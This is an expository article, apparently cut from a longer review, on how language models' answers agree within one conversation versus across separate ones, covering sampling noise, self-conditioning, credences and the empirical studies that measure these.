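# Within-context and across-context coherence in language models

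## Two ways a language model can contradict itself

A large language model is a program that writes text one word at a time, each word depending on the text before it. Its answers are coherent if they could all be true at once or, for probabilities, if they obey the rules of probability. A tester can check for coherence within one conversation or across separate conversations, where the model answers without access to the others. A model that does well within a conversation may do badly across them.

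Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro how likely it was that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 1, 2026, and got 35%. In a separate conversation, they asked how likely it was that China would not do so, and got 88%. Exactly one of the two had to happen, so the figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 123%. Anyone who took them as fair prices would pay $1.23 for a pair of tickets, each worth $1 if its outcome happened, and get back $1 whatever China did.

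If both questions come in one conversation, the 35% is part of the text the model uses to produce its second answer, and it only has to subtract to get 65%. If the questions come in the opposite order, a first answer of 88% would lead to a second of 12%. Neither conversation would contain a contradiction, yet the model would have put the chance of a blockade at 35% in one and 12% in the other. A model can also contradict itself within a single conversation, answering 35% and then 88% a few lines later, but then the user can at least see both figures.

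Filbry and colleagues tested three models on 30 such scenarios, both across separate conversations and within a single one. Some scenarios paired a claim with its negation, some paired two wordings of one event, and some used nested events. For example, Gemini gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026, but a 90% chance that it would close below $140, even though any close below $140 is also below $150. Across separate conversations, more than half the scenarios broke the rule for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma 4, an open model from Google. A gap of one percentage point counts the same as a gap of 23, and the models' answers had some randomness in them, so part of the inconsistency across separate conversations may be noise.

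### Weights, context and sampling

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting how text continues. In ordinary use, the weights then stay fixed, but the context changes. The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next token (a word or a piece of one), including the instructions, the conversation so far and the model's own earlier output. The model uses its weights and the context to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the context and repeats the process.

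A conversation, on this mechanism, is a document that keeps getting longer. In the same-conversation runs of Filbry and colleagues, the earlier question and answer simply stayed in the text above the new question. A new conversation begins with a fresh context, in which none of the model's earlier answers appear. Apart from any standing instructions that the tester puts into both, two fresh contexts have only the weights in common. If the answers in them agree, the agreement has to come from the weights or from chance. (Some chat products copy notes from old conversations into new ones, and a conversation that starts with such notes is not a fresh context in this sense.)

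The software also picks the token by chance, drawing it from the model's probabilities in a step called sampling, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, though commercial services may still return different answers to the same prompt. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and is asked the same question in ten fresh contexts, about three of the answers will be "no", although the model hasn't changed. Such differences are sampling noise. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Consistency in Language Models*, a review of the research, that a high temperature can inflate measured inconsistency by making the model produce words it normally wouldn't.

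Noise grows once the model starts to build on it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning becomes context for the answer. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers on a given case was associated with which piece of reasoning came before the question, even though the weights and the case were identical throughout. Smolin and Wilder therefore distinguish the model, which is a set of weights, from an instance, which is those weights together with a particular text.

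### The two forms of coherence

A language model has within-context coherence if the statements it makes in one context agree with each other, and across-context coherence if the statements it makes in separate contexts agree. Earlier statements in a context are part of the input for later ones, but statements in separate contexts are not part of each other's input.

The same standard of agreement applies within a context and across contexts. A model that affirms a claim should deny its negation, and the probabilities it assigns to the two (its credences) should sum to 1. Within one context, the model can see its first answer and make the second agree with it, even if the first was a product of noise. Across contexts it can't see its other answers, so the weights have to produce consistent answers without that help. The section "Coherence across contexts: what is varied and what is measured"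 covers how a tester varies the contexts and how much disagreement to attribute to sampling noise.

Researchers do not use these two terms, or any alternatives, consistently. Novikova and colleagues found no commonly accepted definition of consistency, and the definitions in use sometimes contradict one another. In a given paper, a "consistent" model may be one that repeats its answer when asked the same question again, gives the same answer to different wordings of a question, or gives an explanation that matches its conclusion.

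### Coherence is not accuracy

A model can give the same wrong answer every time it is asked a question. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models answered each question of the American law-school admission test five times. On an official test of 77 questions, they gave the same answer all five times on 92 to 97% of them, and their few mistakes were the same all five times. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, replacing GPT-5's first answer with the most common of its five corrected only 18 answers. Repetition is the easiest kind of across-context coherence to achieve, since the question never changes. But five identical answers would have given a tester without an answer key no reason to suspect a mistake.

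A model can also answer one question correctly and contradict that answer on the next. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 simple logic questions, each with four reformulations whose correct answers follow from the answer to the original. One question states that if it is raining then the ground is wet, and that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. A reformulation asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model running without extended reasoning, answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but answered all five versions correctly in only 60.3% of the sets. In nearly all the sets it failed, then, it answered the original correctly and at least one reformulation incorrectly. Gu and Chen ran the model at temperature 0, so sampling noise explains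 little of this. By contrast, o4-mini, an OpenAI model built for reasoning, answered all five versions correctly in 96.9% of the sets.

True statements never contradict each other, so a model that was right about everything would also be coherent. A contradiction therefore proves that there is a mistake somewhere, without showing where. Agreement doesn't prove that the answers are right, although it is often good evidence that they are. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence in front of each question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, and measured how far the answers shifted. They then calculated how often a correct answer would score as steadier than an incorrect one, where chance would give 0.5. Steadiness was a very good sign of a correct answer on a set of arithmetic word problems,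 where the figure averaged 0.917 over 16 models, but a poor one on high-school statistics, where it averaged 0.597.

### What "belief" can mean for a model

If a model has no beliefs, conflicts between its answers are not obviously a fault. A parrot that has learned two incompatible sentences is not irrational. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) address this problem by distinguishing the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of a standard that applies to them, whereas a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it.

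Hofweber and colleagues base their answer on what a model's internal states are for. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas an act of imagining, for example, is not. A model that has only been pretrained on a large body of text has the task of predicting that text, so an internal state that helped it predict a popular falsehood would be working as it should. The text also contains many contradictions, so requiring the model to be coherent would conflict with its task. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs and that norms of coherence do not apply to it.

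Most publicly used models have had further training, in which people rate the answers and developers adjust the weights to earn better ratings. Hofweber and colleagues argue that where raters reward truthfulness, the model's internal states acquire truth as part of their purpose and can count as beliefs. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so coherence becomes a requirement. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the argument's weak point, which is that raters can reward only what they take to be true. A rater who judges one conversation at a time also cannot mark down an answer for contradicting one in another conversation.

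For beliefs that come in degrees they need a measure, and they build one from the model's next-word probabilities. Ask whether a claim is the case. Add up the probability of every reply that amounts to "yes", do the same for "no", and leave out evasions:

credence = probability of assent ÷ (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, with the rest going to refusals, its credence is 0.75. The formula doesn't require the credences in a claim and its negation to sum to 1, so a model can count as incoherent under this measure. The measure would fail for a model that lies, because it assumes that the replies reflect what the model believes.

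To explain why credences should sum to 1, Hofweber and colleagues appeal to a result that the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. The Taiwan figures illustrate it. We can score a pair of credences by squaring the distance of each from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false) and adding the squares, so that lower is better. Gemini's 0.35 and 0.88 score about 1.197 if the blockade happens and 0.137 if it does not. Subtracting 0.115 from each gives 0.235 and 0.765, which sum to 1 and score about 1.170 and 0.110. The coherent pair is closer to the truth either way. Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of credences like this one, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever happens, so anything that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent.

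*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) makes the sceptical case with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other has to guess it. On this account, a model asked to think of an object never settles on one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and many objects fit them until late in the game. Likewise, the model never settles on a single character to present. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) adds that a user can go back to an earlier moment in a conversation, ask for a new reply and follow a different branch. If this is right, any good continuation of the text would be coherent, so coherence inside a conversation is not evidence of an underlying belief.

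Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, supply evidence that favours the sceptics. They took five commitments that people hardly ever give up, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat, and pressed 16 models to abandon them. They appealed to friendship and raised general doubts about knowledge, but gave no evidence against the claims themselves. Models gave way on each of the five in some conversations, though some newer models held out longer. They looked for at least one path to failure, so the results do not measure how often models fail. Because the models rejected the falsehoods at first, the results show that text in the context can override what the weights would otherwise produce, not that the starting answers were unstable.

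On the other side, *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) contends that the usual arguments against minds in language models tend to assume their conclusions. Smolin and Wilder ask the narrower question of whether supposing that a model has a belief helps predict its answers. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields, one of which was screening for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For the most capable models, a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the others well, ranking them correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. It did much worse for weak models. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the number is a belief.

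A stricter notion requires a claim to keep its support when it is considered alongside other claims. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" when asked about each separately, but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The claim that Oslo is in Norway is then more fragile than the claim about Paris.

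From here on, "belief" means a pattern in a model's answers that stays stable across separate contexts and across changes that should not matter. Using the word does not imply that the model experiences or understands anything. Beliefs in this sense can conflict, since a model could give 35% and 88% to the two Taiwan questions every time. This usage does not depend on whether Hofweber and colleagues are right about norms. Someone who relies on a model's answers has reason to want them to agree, whether or not the model is at fault when they don't.

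### When nobody can check the answers

People increasingly want to ask models questions they cannot answer themselves, such as those that call for forecasts or for technical judgements beyond the reviewer's competence. Even without an answer key, a consistency check can compare the model's answers with one another (see "Checking a model with separate queries"). Wu and colleagues liken this to cross-examination, in which a witness gains credibility by giving the same account under repeated questioning. A model questioned in separate contexts cannot see its earlier answers, but in a single context it can see them and stay consistent with them even if they are false, like a witness holding a transcript of earlier testimony.

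A model can make the same mistake consistently, and that risk may be greatest on hard questions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares repeated runs of four models on tasks with several steps. Overall, the models were right on 82 to 87% of the tasks where their runs were similar and 41 to 65% of those where the runs diverged. On the hard tasks, however, three of the four models were less accurate when their runs were more consistent.

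## Coherence within one context: how earlier answers shape later ones

When a user asks two questions, q1 and q2, in one conversation, the model's first answer, a1, is in view when it produces the second, a2. The probability of the second answer is therefore

p(a2 | q1, a1, q2)

In a fresh context, the probability of answer a2 to question q2 is p(a2 | q2), where the bar means "given". After an earlier question q1 and answer a1, it is p(a2 | q1, a1, q2). Part of the difference comes from the wording of q1, which may make the model more likely to produce related content. The part that comes from a1 is self-conditioning, the effect of a model's own earlier output on what it produces next.

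The first answer affects later ones because the model learned from text in which people mostly stick to what they have just said. A writer who puts the chance of a blockade at 35% in one line rarely puts the chance of no blockade at 88% in the next. The 35% therefore helps the model predict how the text will continue, even if it is a poor estimate of the chance of a blockade.

Suppose a model is nearly undecided about a claim. Asked in separate fresh contexts, it affirms the claim with probability 0.6 and denies the negation with probability 0.6. The two answers agree if it affirms the claim and denies the negation (0.36) or denies the claim and affirms the negation (0.16), so they agree 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. If both questions are asked in one conversation, the model might match its first answer 95% of the time. About 60% of conversations would then begin by affirming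 the claim and 40% by denying it, and nearly all of them would be coherent, even though the model's weights hold no firmer view than before. The same process can make a model defend an early mistake with further mistakes that fit it, which researchers call hallucination snowballing (see "How agreement inside a conversation hides contradictions between conversations").

### Agreement without a settled choice

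The sceptical account of twenty questions is that the model never settles on an object and just gives answers that fit its earlier ones. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. They gave a model ten numbers or ten named things, labelled 0 to 9, and told it to choose one secretly. A second model then asked yes-or-no questions. After every answer, the researchers copied the conversation into a side branch, asked there which label the model had chosen, and discarded the branch so that their question would not affect the main game.

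GPT-4o changed its secret choice at 43% of turns in number games and 23% in object games. It changed its choice at least once in every game, yet a judge model found no contradictions in its answers. GPT-4o ran at temperature 0, so random word choice explains little of these changes. DeepSeek-V3.1 contradicted itself in 81% of number games. With extended reasoning, it contradicted itself in 29% but changed its secret number more often, at 54% of turns instead of 38%. The models kept to a choice only when the conversation stated it outright.

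The game is unusual because the model has to remember an arbitrary choice that it never writes down. For a factual question, the weights may well supply a firm answer. Luo and colleagues do show that a conversation can be free of contradictions even when no fixed choice underlies it. To measure how much self-conditioning matters for factual questions, an experimenter has to compare the same model's later answers with and without its first answer in the context.

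### Showing or hiding the first answer

An experimenter can delete a language model's earlier answer from its context, but can't make a person forget an answer they have just given. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) relied on this kind of deletion in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees.

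A second prompt then repeated the question and showed either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place. It also included advice attributed to another language model, whose accuracy was given as between 50% and 100%. The experimenters invented this adviser and chose its advice, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was replaced by "xx". The prompt ended with permission to change the answer and a request for a final one. The experimenters tested every question in all 36 combinations of the two answer displays, three kinds of advice and six accuracy levels.

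Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice was blank, it never changed a visible answer but changed a hidden one in roughly one case in eight, going by the averages that Kumaran and colleagues report. Those changes come from sampling noise and small differences between the prompts, because the blank advice added no information. Showing the model its first answer was therefore enough to prevent these changes.

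Most of the gap between 13.1% and 32.5% comes from the cases with opposing advice, and there the models differed:

| Model | Questions per version | Fewer changes of mind with answer shown, overall | Changed under opposing advice, answer hidden | Changed under opposing advice, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,000 | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 500 | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% |
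| GPT-4o | 500 | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 150 | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% |

When nobody objected, GPT-4o changed its answer in 0.7% of cases if the answer was visible and 35.2% if it was hidden, but it gave way to an objection almost as readily in both conditions. The pattern also holds for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, did not follow the advice, which left little to analyse. All of these models date from 2025 or before. Separately, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues looked for the same tendency in 19 models acting as evaluators, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*. Psychologists call the human habit of thinking better of an option after choosing it "choice-supportive bias".

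Kumaran and colleagues also read the model's credence in its first choice from its output probabilities. With blank advice, Gemma 3 12B's credence ended, on average, almost where it started when the answer was hidden, but 0.21 too high when the answer was shown. The model had drawn that answer from its own probabilities, so seeing it again gave it no new information about where Ban Pa Sak is and should not have changed its credence.

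Opposing advice produced an error in the other direction. Someone who is 80% sure of option b, and hears that a source with 70% accuracy chose a, should work out

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

and keep the answer with less confidence. At that accuracy, and with its own answer hidden, Gemma was more likely than not to switch unless its credence had been above 0.96. Even at 50% accuracy, where the adviser is no better than a coin, it tended to switch if its credence was below 0.77. On average it moved 2.58 times as far as it should have in response to opposing advice, and only about 1.1 times as far in response to supporting advice. When Gemma could see its answer the two errors partly cancelled, and its credence after opposing advice was 0.09 too high instead of 0.30 too low. A model that holds to its answer under criticism may therefore look well judged because one bias is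 offsetting another.

### Whether the answer has to be the model's own

Kumaran and colleagues tested several simpler explanations for the model's tendency to keep its earlier answer. One was that the model copies the letter it sees without looking at the question again. To check this, they asked which of two numbers was even, a task the model always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the visible answer was its own correct one, so it was not just copying. But the model is certain which number is even, and it might well keep a planted answer more often when it is less certain, as with the latitude of a Thai town.

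Another possible explanation is that the model relies more on text in the context than on knowledge stored in its weights, so it may favor an answer it can see over a latitude it only partly remembers. To test this, researchers put 400 made-up cities with four-letter names in the prompt, along with their latitudes. The effect remained even though the context contained everything the model needed. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when its earlier answer was shown and 33.2% when it was hidden.

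The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different language model of similar size. The model then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself, as people do, and is not simply anchored to any answer it can see.

We would also expect this result from a good predictor of text, since people in conversations defend their own answers more than a stranger's. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a model's agreement with earlier statements in a context depends on who it takes their author to be. The model can infer this only from the text.

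### Conversation history and personality tests

An experimenter can therefore replace a model's earlier answers and see how its later ones change. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *CAPE*, using a personality questionnaire of 120 statements, such as "You worry about things", which a model rates from (A) "very accurate" to (E) "very inaccurate". Without intervention, the models chose the neutral option (C) only two or three times in 120. When the researchers changed every earlier answer in the conversation to (C), GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely, continuing the pattern the researchers had inserted.

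The main experiment used the models' real answers. Sandhan and colleagues gave the questionnaire to seven models, either with each statement in a fresh context or with all 120 in one conversation. They repeated each version three times, changing something that should make no difference, such as the order of the options. When the order changed, GPT-4-Turbo gave 45% of the statements the same rating all three times with fresh contexts, and 91% when it could see its earlier ratings. Most of the other models also became more consistent when they could see their earlier ratings, though not under every kind of change. When the instructions changed instead, GPT-4-Turbo's figure fell from 53% with fresh contexts to 33% with its earlier ratings visible.

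The three runs were separate conversations, so in this case a visible history improved agreement between contexts. But the conversations had the same statements in the same order, and each model's early ratings served as examples for its later ones. The history also changed the measured personality, most of all in the two GPT models. GPT-4-Turbo's ratings were more repeatable in a long conversation, but they described a different personality from its ratings in fresh contexts.

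By contrast, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was less consistent when it could see its earlier answers. At full size, it gave the same rating all three times to 64% of statements in fresh contexts, but to only 14% with the history in view. Sandhan and colleagues suggest that it reasoned too much about its earlier answers, sometimes trying to match them and sometimes looking for the pattern the user wanted.

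The steadier ratings were not always consistent with each other. Sandhan and colleagues picked out 38 pairs of statements that mean nearly the same, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", and 73 pairs that conflict, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". The models mostly gave matching answers to the similar pairs but often failed to give opposite answers to the conflicting ones. A model that has been agreeing with statements can easily agree with both halves of a conflicting pair, because continuing a pattern only requires an answer that resembles the earlier ones. To avoid the contradiction, the model has to work out what its earlier answer rules out, which took a simple subtraction in the Taiwan question.

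### Asking the same question again and again

If a model's answers influence its later answers, its credence may wander as a conversation goes on. Probability theory has a standard for how much wandering is acceptable. Suppose a model's credence in option A is 0.6 and in option B is 0.4. It draws an answer, which joins the context. If the answer was A, its credence in A rises to 0.7, and if it was B, the credence falls to 0.45. On average the new credence is

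0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6

which is where it began. A sequence in which the expected next value always equals the present one is called a martingale. In symbols, if c is the credence after n answers, the requirement is

E[c(n+1) | a1, …, an] = c(n)

where E stands for the average over what the model might answer next. Now suppose that the credence rose to 0.8 after an A and fell only to 0.5 after a B. The average would be 0.68, so the model would be on course to grow more confident in A by rereading its own answers. It would have learned nothing on the way, and a reasoner who could foresee the rise ought to have made it at the start.

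*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, ICML 2026) measured this on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Falck and colleagues had earlier found that language models broke the martingale rule on artificial tasks such as generating random numbers. Using a method they call prompted predictive resampling, Kim and colleagues told a model to answer one question many times in a row, one letter per line, and calculated its credence in every option after each answer. Averaged over many runs on a question from a common-sense test, the credences of Llama 3.1 8B drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a steady average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale.

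They suggest that the model's list of answers comes to summarize its own uncertainty, with five As in a row indicating more confidence than a mixture. Consistent with this, the early drift shrank when they put five "seed" answers into the prompt, each of which the model had given when asked the question in the ordinary way in a separate context. The seeds show how the model tends to answer without its earlier answers in view, which is information that a single conversation normally lacks.

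The seeds also restored Llama's accuracy. On the common-sense test, it got 78% of the questions right when asked directly, 50% when Kim and colleagues averaged its long lists of repeated answers, and 78% again when the lists began with five seeds. The same happened on two other tests. The unseeded lists were converging on something less accurate than a single direct answer. Kim and colleagues also trained the models to start with the credences they would otherwise have reached later. This sharply reduced the drift but did not always bring credences closer to how often the answers were right. They tested only two models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, both small by 2026 standards.

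The martingale rule allows a good deal of self-conditioning. In the example that obeys it, the model moves to 0.7 if it first draws A and to 0.45 if it first draws B, and further draws can widen the gap. Two conversations that start from the same weights and the same question can therefore settle at different credences without either drifting in a predictable way. Kim and colleagues treat the spread of these end points as a measure of the model's uncertainty, but a user who has only one of the conversations sees a single steady number.

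### When the rest of the context changes

A model that resists contradicting its own earlier answers may still change its position in response to other material in a long context. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, had them do something that filled the context, and then asked again. In one version, two models from different companies took opposite sides on moral dilemmas and on whether to help with risky requests. After ten rounds, GPT-5's stated position had changed in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 by supplying relevant facts, GPT-5's figure rose to 72.7%.

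Models also changed their positions after reading, without anyone arguing with them. Geng and colleagues gave models up to 80,000 words of political writing and asked them 51 survey questions before and after. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of the questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, adds that models moved toward the politics of the books they read, whether conservative or progressive. This is evidence against sampling noise as the main cause, although some answers would surely have changed if the questions had just been asked twice. The debate figures also come from a demanding set of cases, because Geng and colleagues chose requests that one model accepted and the other refused.

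Models are sometimes right to change position. In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model should revise its beliefs in response to some of what it encounters in a long interaction, but not all of it. For example, a debate may contain a good argument, or a book may contain relevant facts. Geng and colleagues tested whether facts caused the changes they saw by blanking out the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. On a selection of conservative books and topics where Grok 4 had changed position 90% of the time, it still did so 83 to 90% of the time with up to 200 sentences blanked out. Grok therefore seems to have picked up the books' general outlook rather than particular points about topics such as gun control. This result may not be general, because DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was only 17% to begin with and fell to 7% with 200 sentences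 blanked out.

They also tested the models' behaviour with tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position. After the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet's choices had changed in 40.0% of cases, but its stated positions in only 24.9%. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases, less often than its stated positions. In longer attempts at persuasion, stated positions changed early and then levelled off, while choices kept changing. Checking only whether a model's statements agree would miss some of these changes.

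Answering a question consistently in fresh contexts gives a model only limited protection against being swayed by other text in its context. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Illusions of Confidence?* that a model could answer a factual question correctly in every one of many samples and still get it wrong under mild interference from the context.

A model that knows the right answer will tend to give it both before and after the context grows, so it is hard to tell how much these findings reflect unstable beliefs and how much they reflect weak ability. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, presented at the language-processing conference ACL, by using multiple-choice questions on which every option counts as correct. A model fails only if it contradicts itself as the context grows, and the format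 lets the researchers separate reasoning errors from biases. Size alone did not make models more consistent. (For the effect of size on self-conditioning, see "How each form changes as models become more capable".) Further training on code and mathematics did help, but the models with that training also made more logical failures. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent belief and surface consistency need not go together. Sandhan and colleagues had similarly found steady ratings that contradicted one another.

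### What agreement in one context is evidence of

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more likely under the first. The nearly undecided model from earlier affirms a claim with probability 0.6, while a settled model might affirm it with probability 0.99. Within one conversation, the settled model might match its first answer 99% of the time and the undecided one 95%. A tester who asks about the claim and its negation in five conversations would then find agreement in all five 95% of the time with the settled model and 77% of the time with the undecided one. This result barely helps to tell them apart. If the tester instead asks every question in a separate context, five agreements out of five happen 90% of the time with the settled model and 4% with the undecided one. These numbers are invented, but the experiment with hidden answers suggests that the problem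 is real. With blank advice, Gemma never changed an answer it could see, even those it would have changed had they been hidden.

Agreement within a conversation is better evidence of a skill than agreement across conversations. To reject the negation of an earlier statement, a model has to find that statement, identify how the new question bears on it, and answer accordingly. Someone using a model to draft a contract needs the model to do this, but may not care whether another conversation would have produced a different contract.

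Within one context, contradictions are more informative than agreement. When answers from separate contexts conflict, the cause may be sampling noise, and the model did not have access to one answer when it produced the other. If a model agrees with "You distrust people" and later in the same conversation agrees with "You trust what people say", its first answer was in the context when it gave the second. Either it failed to detect the conflict, or something else in the context influenced the second answer more than the first answer did.

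## Coherence across contexts: what is varied and what is measured

Two answers from separate contexts can disagree for several reasons, and what the tester changes between queries determines which reasons are possible. The tester can send the identical prompt again, so that only the random choice of words differs. The tester can also reword the question, surround it with irrelevant text, or ask a different question whose answer bears logically on the original.

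| What changes | Example | What disagreement can show | What agreement leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random sample | "Is Oslo in Norway?", asked twenty times | How widely the answers to one prompt spread | Whether answers to other prompts fit this one |
| The wording | The same question, rephrased or translated | Sensitivity to phrasing, if the meaning really stayed the same | Whether the model accepts what its answer implies |
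| Irrelevant surrounding text | A remark about Scandinavian weather before the question | Sensitivity to text that should not matter | Whether the model accepts what its answer implies |
| The question itself | "Is Oslo outside Norway?" | Answers or credences that cannot all be right | Whether the answers are true |

Sampling noise can affect every row of the table. If a model answers a reworded question differently, the tester still has to measure how often its answer changes when the original wording is repeated.

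### Sampling noise and incoherent credences

Suppose a tester asks whether a claim is true and, in a fresh context, whether its negation is true. The answers clash if both are "yes" or both are "no". If the model says yes to the claim with probability p and yes to the negation with probability q, then

clash rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose a model is asked, in separate contexts, whether a claim is true and whether its negation is true. Its answers clash if both are yes or both are no. A completely undecided model says yes to each question half the time, so its answers clash 0.25 + 0.25 = 50% of the time. Its credences in the claim and the negation, p and q, still sum to 1, so they are coherent and every clash is sampling noise. A model that says yes to each question 60% of the time clashes only slightly more often, 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time, but its credences sum to 1.2 and are therefore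 incoherent.

The clash rate alone barely distinguishes these two models. A tester would need about 2,500 pairs of answers before a gap of two percentage points reached twice its standard error. Counting the yeses to each question separately takes far fewer answers. With 100 answers to each, the estimated sum for the second model would be around 1.2, with a standard error of about 0.07, so it would be nearly three standard errors from 1.

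The clash rate can miss incoherence completely. When p is 0.5, the formula gives 50% for any value of q, so a model that says yes to the claim half the time and yes to the negation 90% of the time clashes as often as the undecided one. A rate reliably above 50% proves that the credences are incoherent, because a coherent model has q = 1 − p and clashes at a rate of 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. A moderate rate below 50% is compatible with either coherent or incoherent credences.

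Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the noise but creates a different distortion, because the model then always gives its more probable answer. The 60/60 model would answer yes to both questions every time, as would a 51/51 model, whose credences are almost coherent. A 90/40 model would answer yes to the first and no to the second, so its answers would never clash, although its credences sum to 130%. It is better to read the probabilities directly or estimate them from many samples. If the model reasons before answering, the reasoning should be generated separately for each sample, since Smolin and Wilder found that answers following the same reasoning resemble one another.

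### Changing the wording

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, put together about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, from Thanksgiving to euthanasia. They compared a model's answers to paraphrases of a question, translations of it into four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions of it. They also compared answers to different questions on the same topic. For multiple-choice questions, they mostly used the probability the model gave each option instead of counting changed answers. Their measure of inconsistency is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and about 0.46 if the model switches between 100% support and 100% opposition.

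The larger models, with at least 34 billion weights, were fairly consistent on all these comparisons. They were at least as consistent as human volunteers, whom Moore and colleagues tested on paraphrases and on questions within a topic. For questions within a topic, average inconsistency was 0.19 for Llama 3 and 0.29 for people. Llama 3's inconsistency was about 0.4 on euthanasia, close to the maximum, and 0 on women's rights, and people's inconsistency varied similarly across topics. The models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. They were usually somewhat less consistent when they wrote open-ended arguments than when they picked an option.

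The comparison with people is rough, and it is unclear whether it favors people or models. Each volunteer answered a whole group of related questions or paraphrases and could remember the earlier answers, which should have helped them stay consistent. But a volunteer's answer counted as all or nothing, so a nearly undecided person who switched answers was scored as completely reversing, while a model that moved from 51% to 49% was scored as barely changing.

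The measure also gives a perfect score to a model that splits its probability evenly between support and opposition whatever the wording. Surprisingly, models with only pretraining were generally more consistent than the same models after further training. They may hold steadier views, or their probabilities may just stay closer to an even split.

Rewording can also change the question. Moore and colleagues checked the English paraphrases by hand and removed three of 657 on controversial topics. For the other languages, annotators judged the paraphrases equivalent in only 69% of cases, so some apparent inconsistency in those languages could come from correct answers to different questions. Questions on the same topic can also have different answers. For example, a model can say that euthanasia is morally acceptable and still oppose legalizing it without contradicting itself.

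### Adding text that should not matter

One way to avoid changing the meaning is to leave the question as it is and add text before it. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write sentences of 5 to 15 words that were on the subject of each question but neither supported nor contradicted any answer. For example, a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019 followed a remark that an artist might release an EP in any year. A remark like this gives a model no reason to change its answer, whereas the debates and books that Geng and colleagues used could have. To check that the sentences were neutral, Wu and colleagues counted correct answers with and without them on one of their tests and found no consistent shift in either direction across 26 models.

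For each question they sampled 30 answers without added text and 30 with it, at temperature 1. Their score, Cross-Contextual Consistency or C3, is 1 minus a normalized distance between the two sets of answers. For questions with fixed options, let pᵢ be the share of answers that choose option i without the added text, and qᵢ the share with it. Given enough samples, the main version of the score comes to

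C3 = 1 − ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

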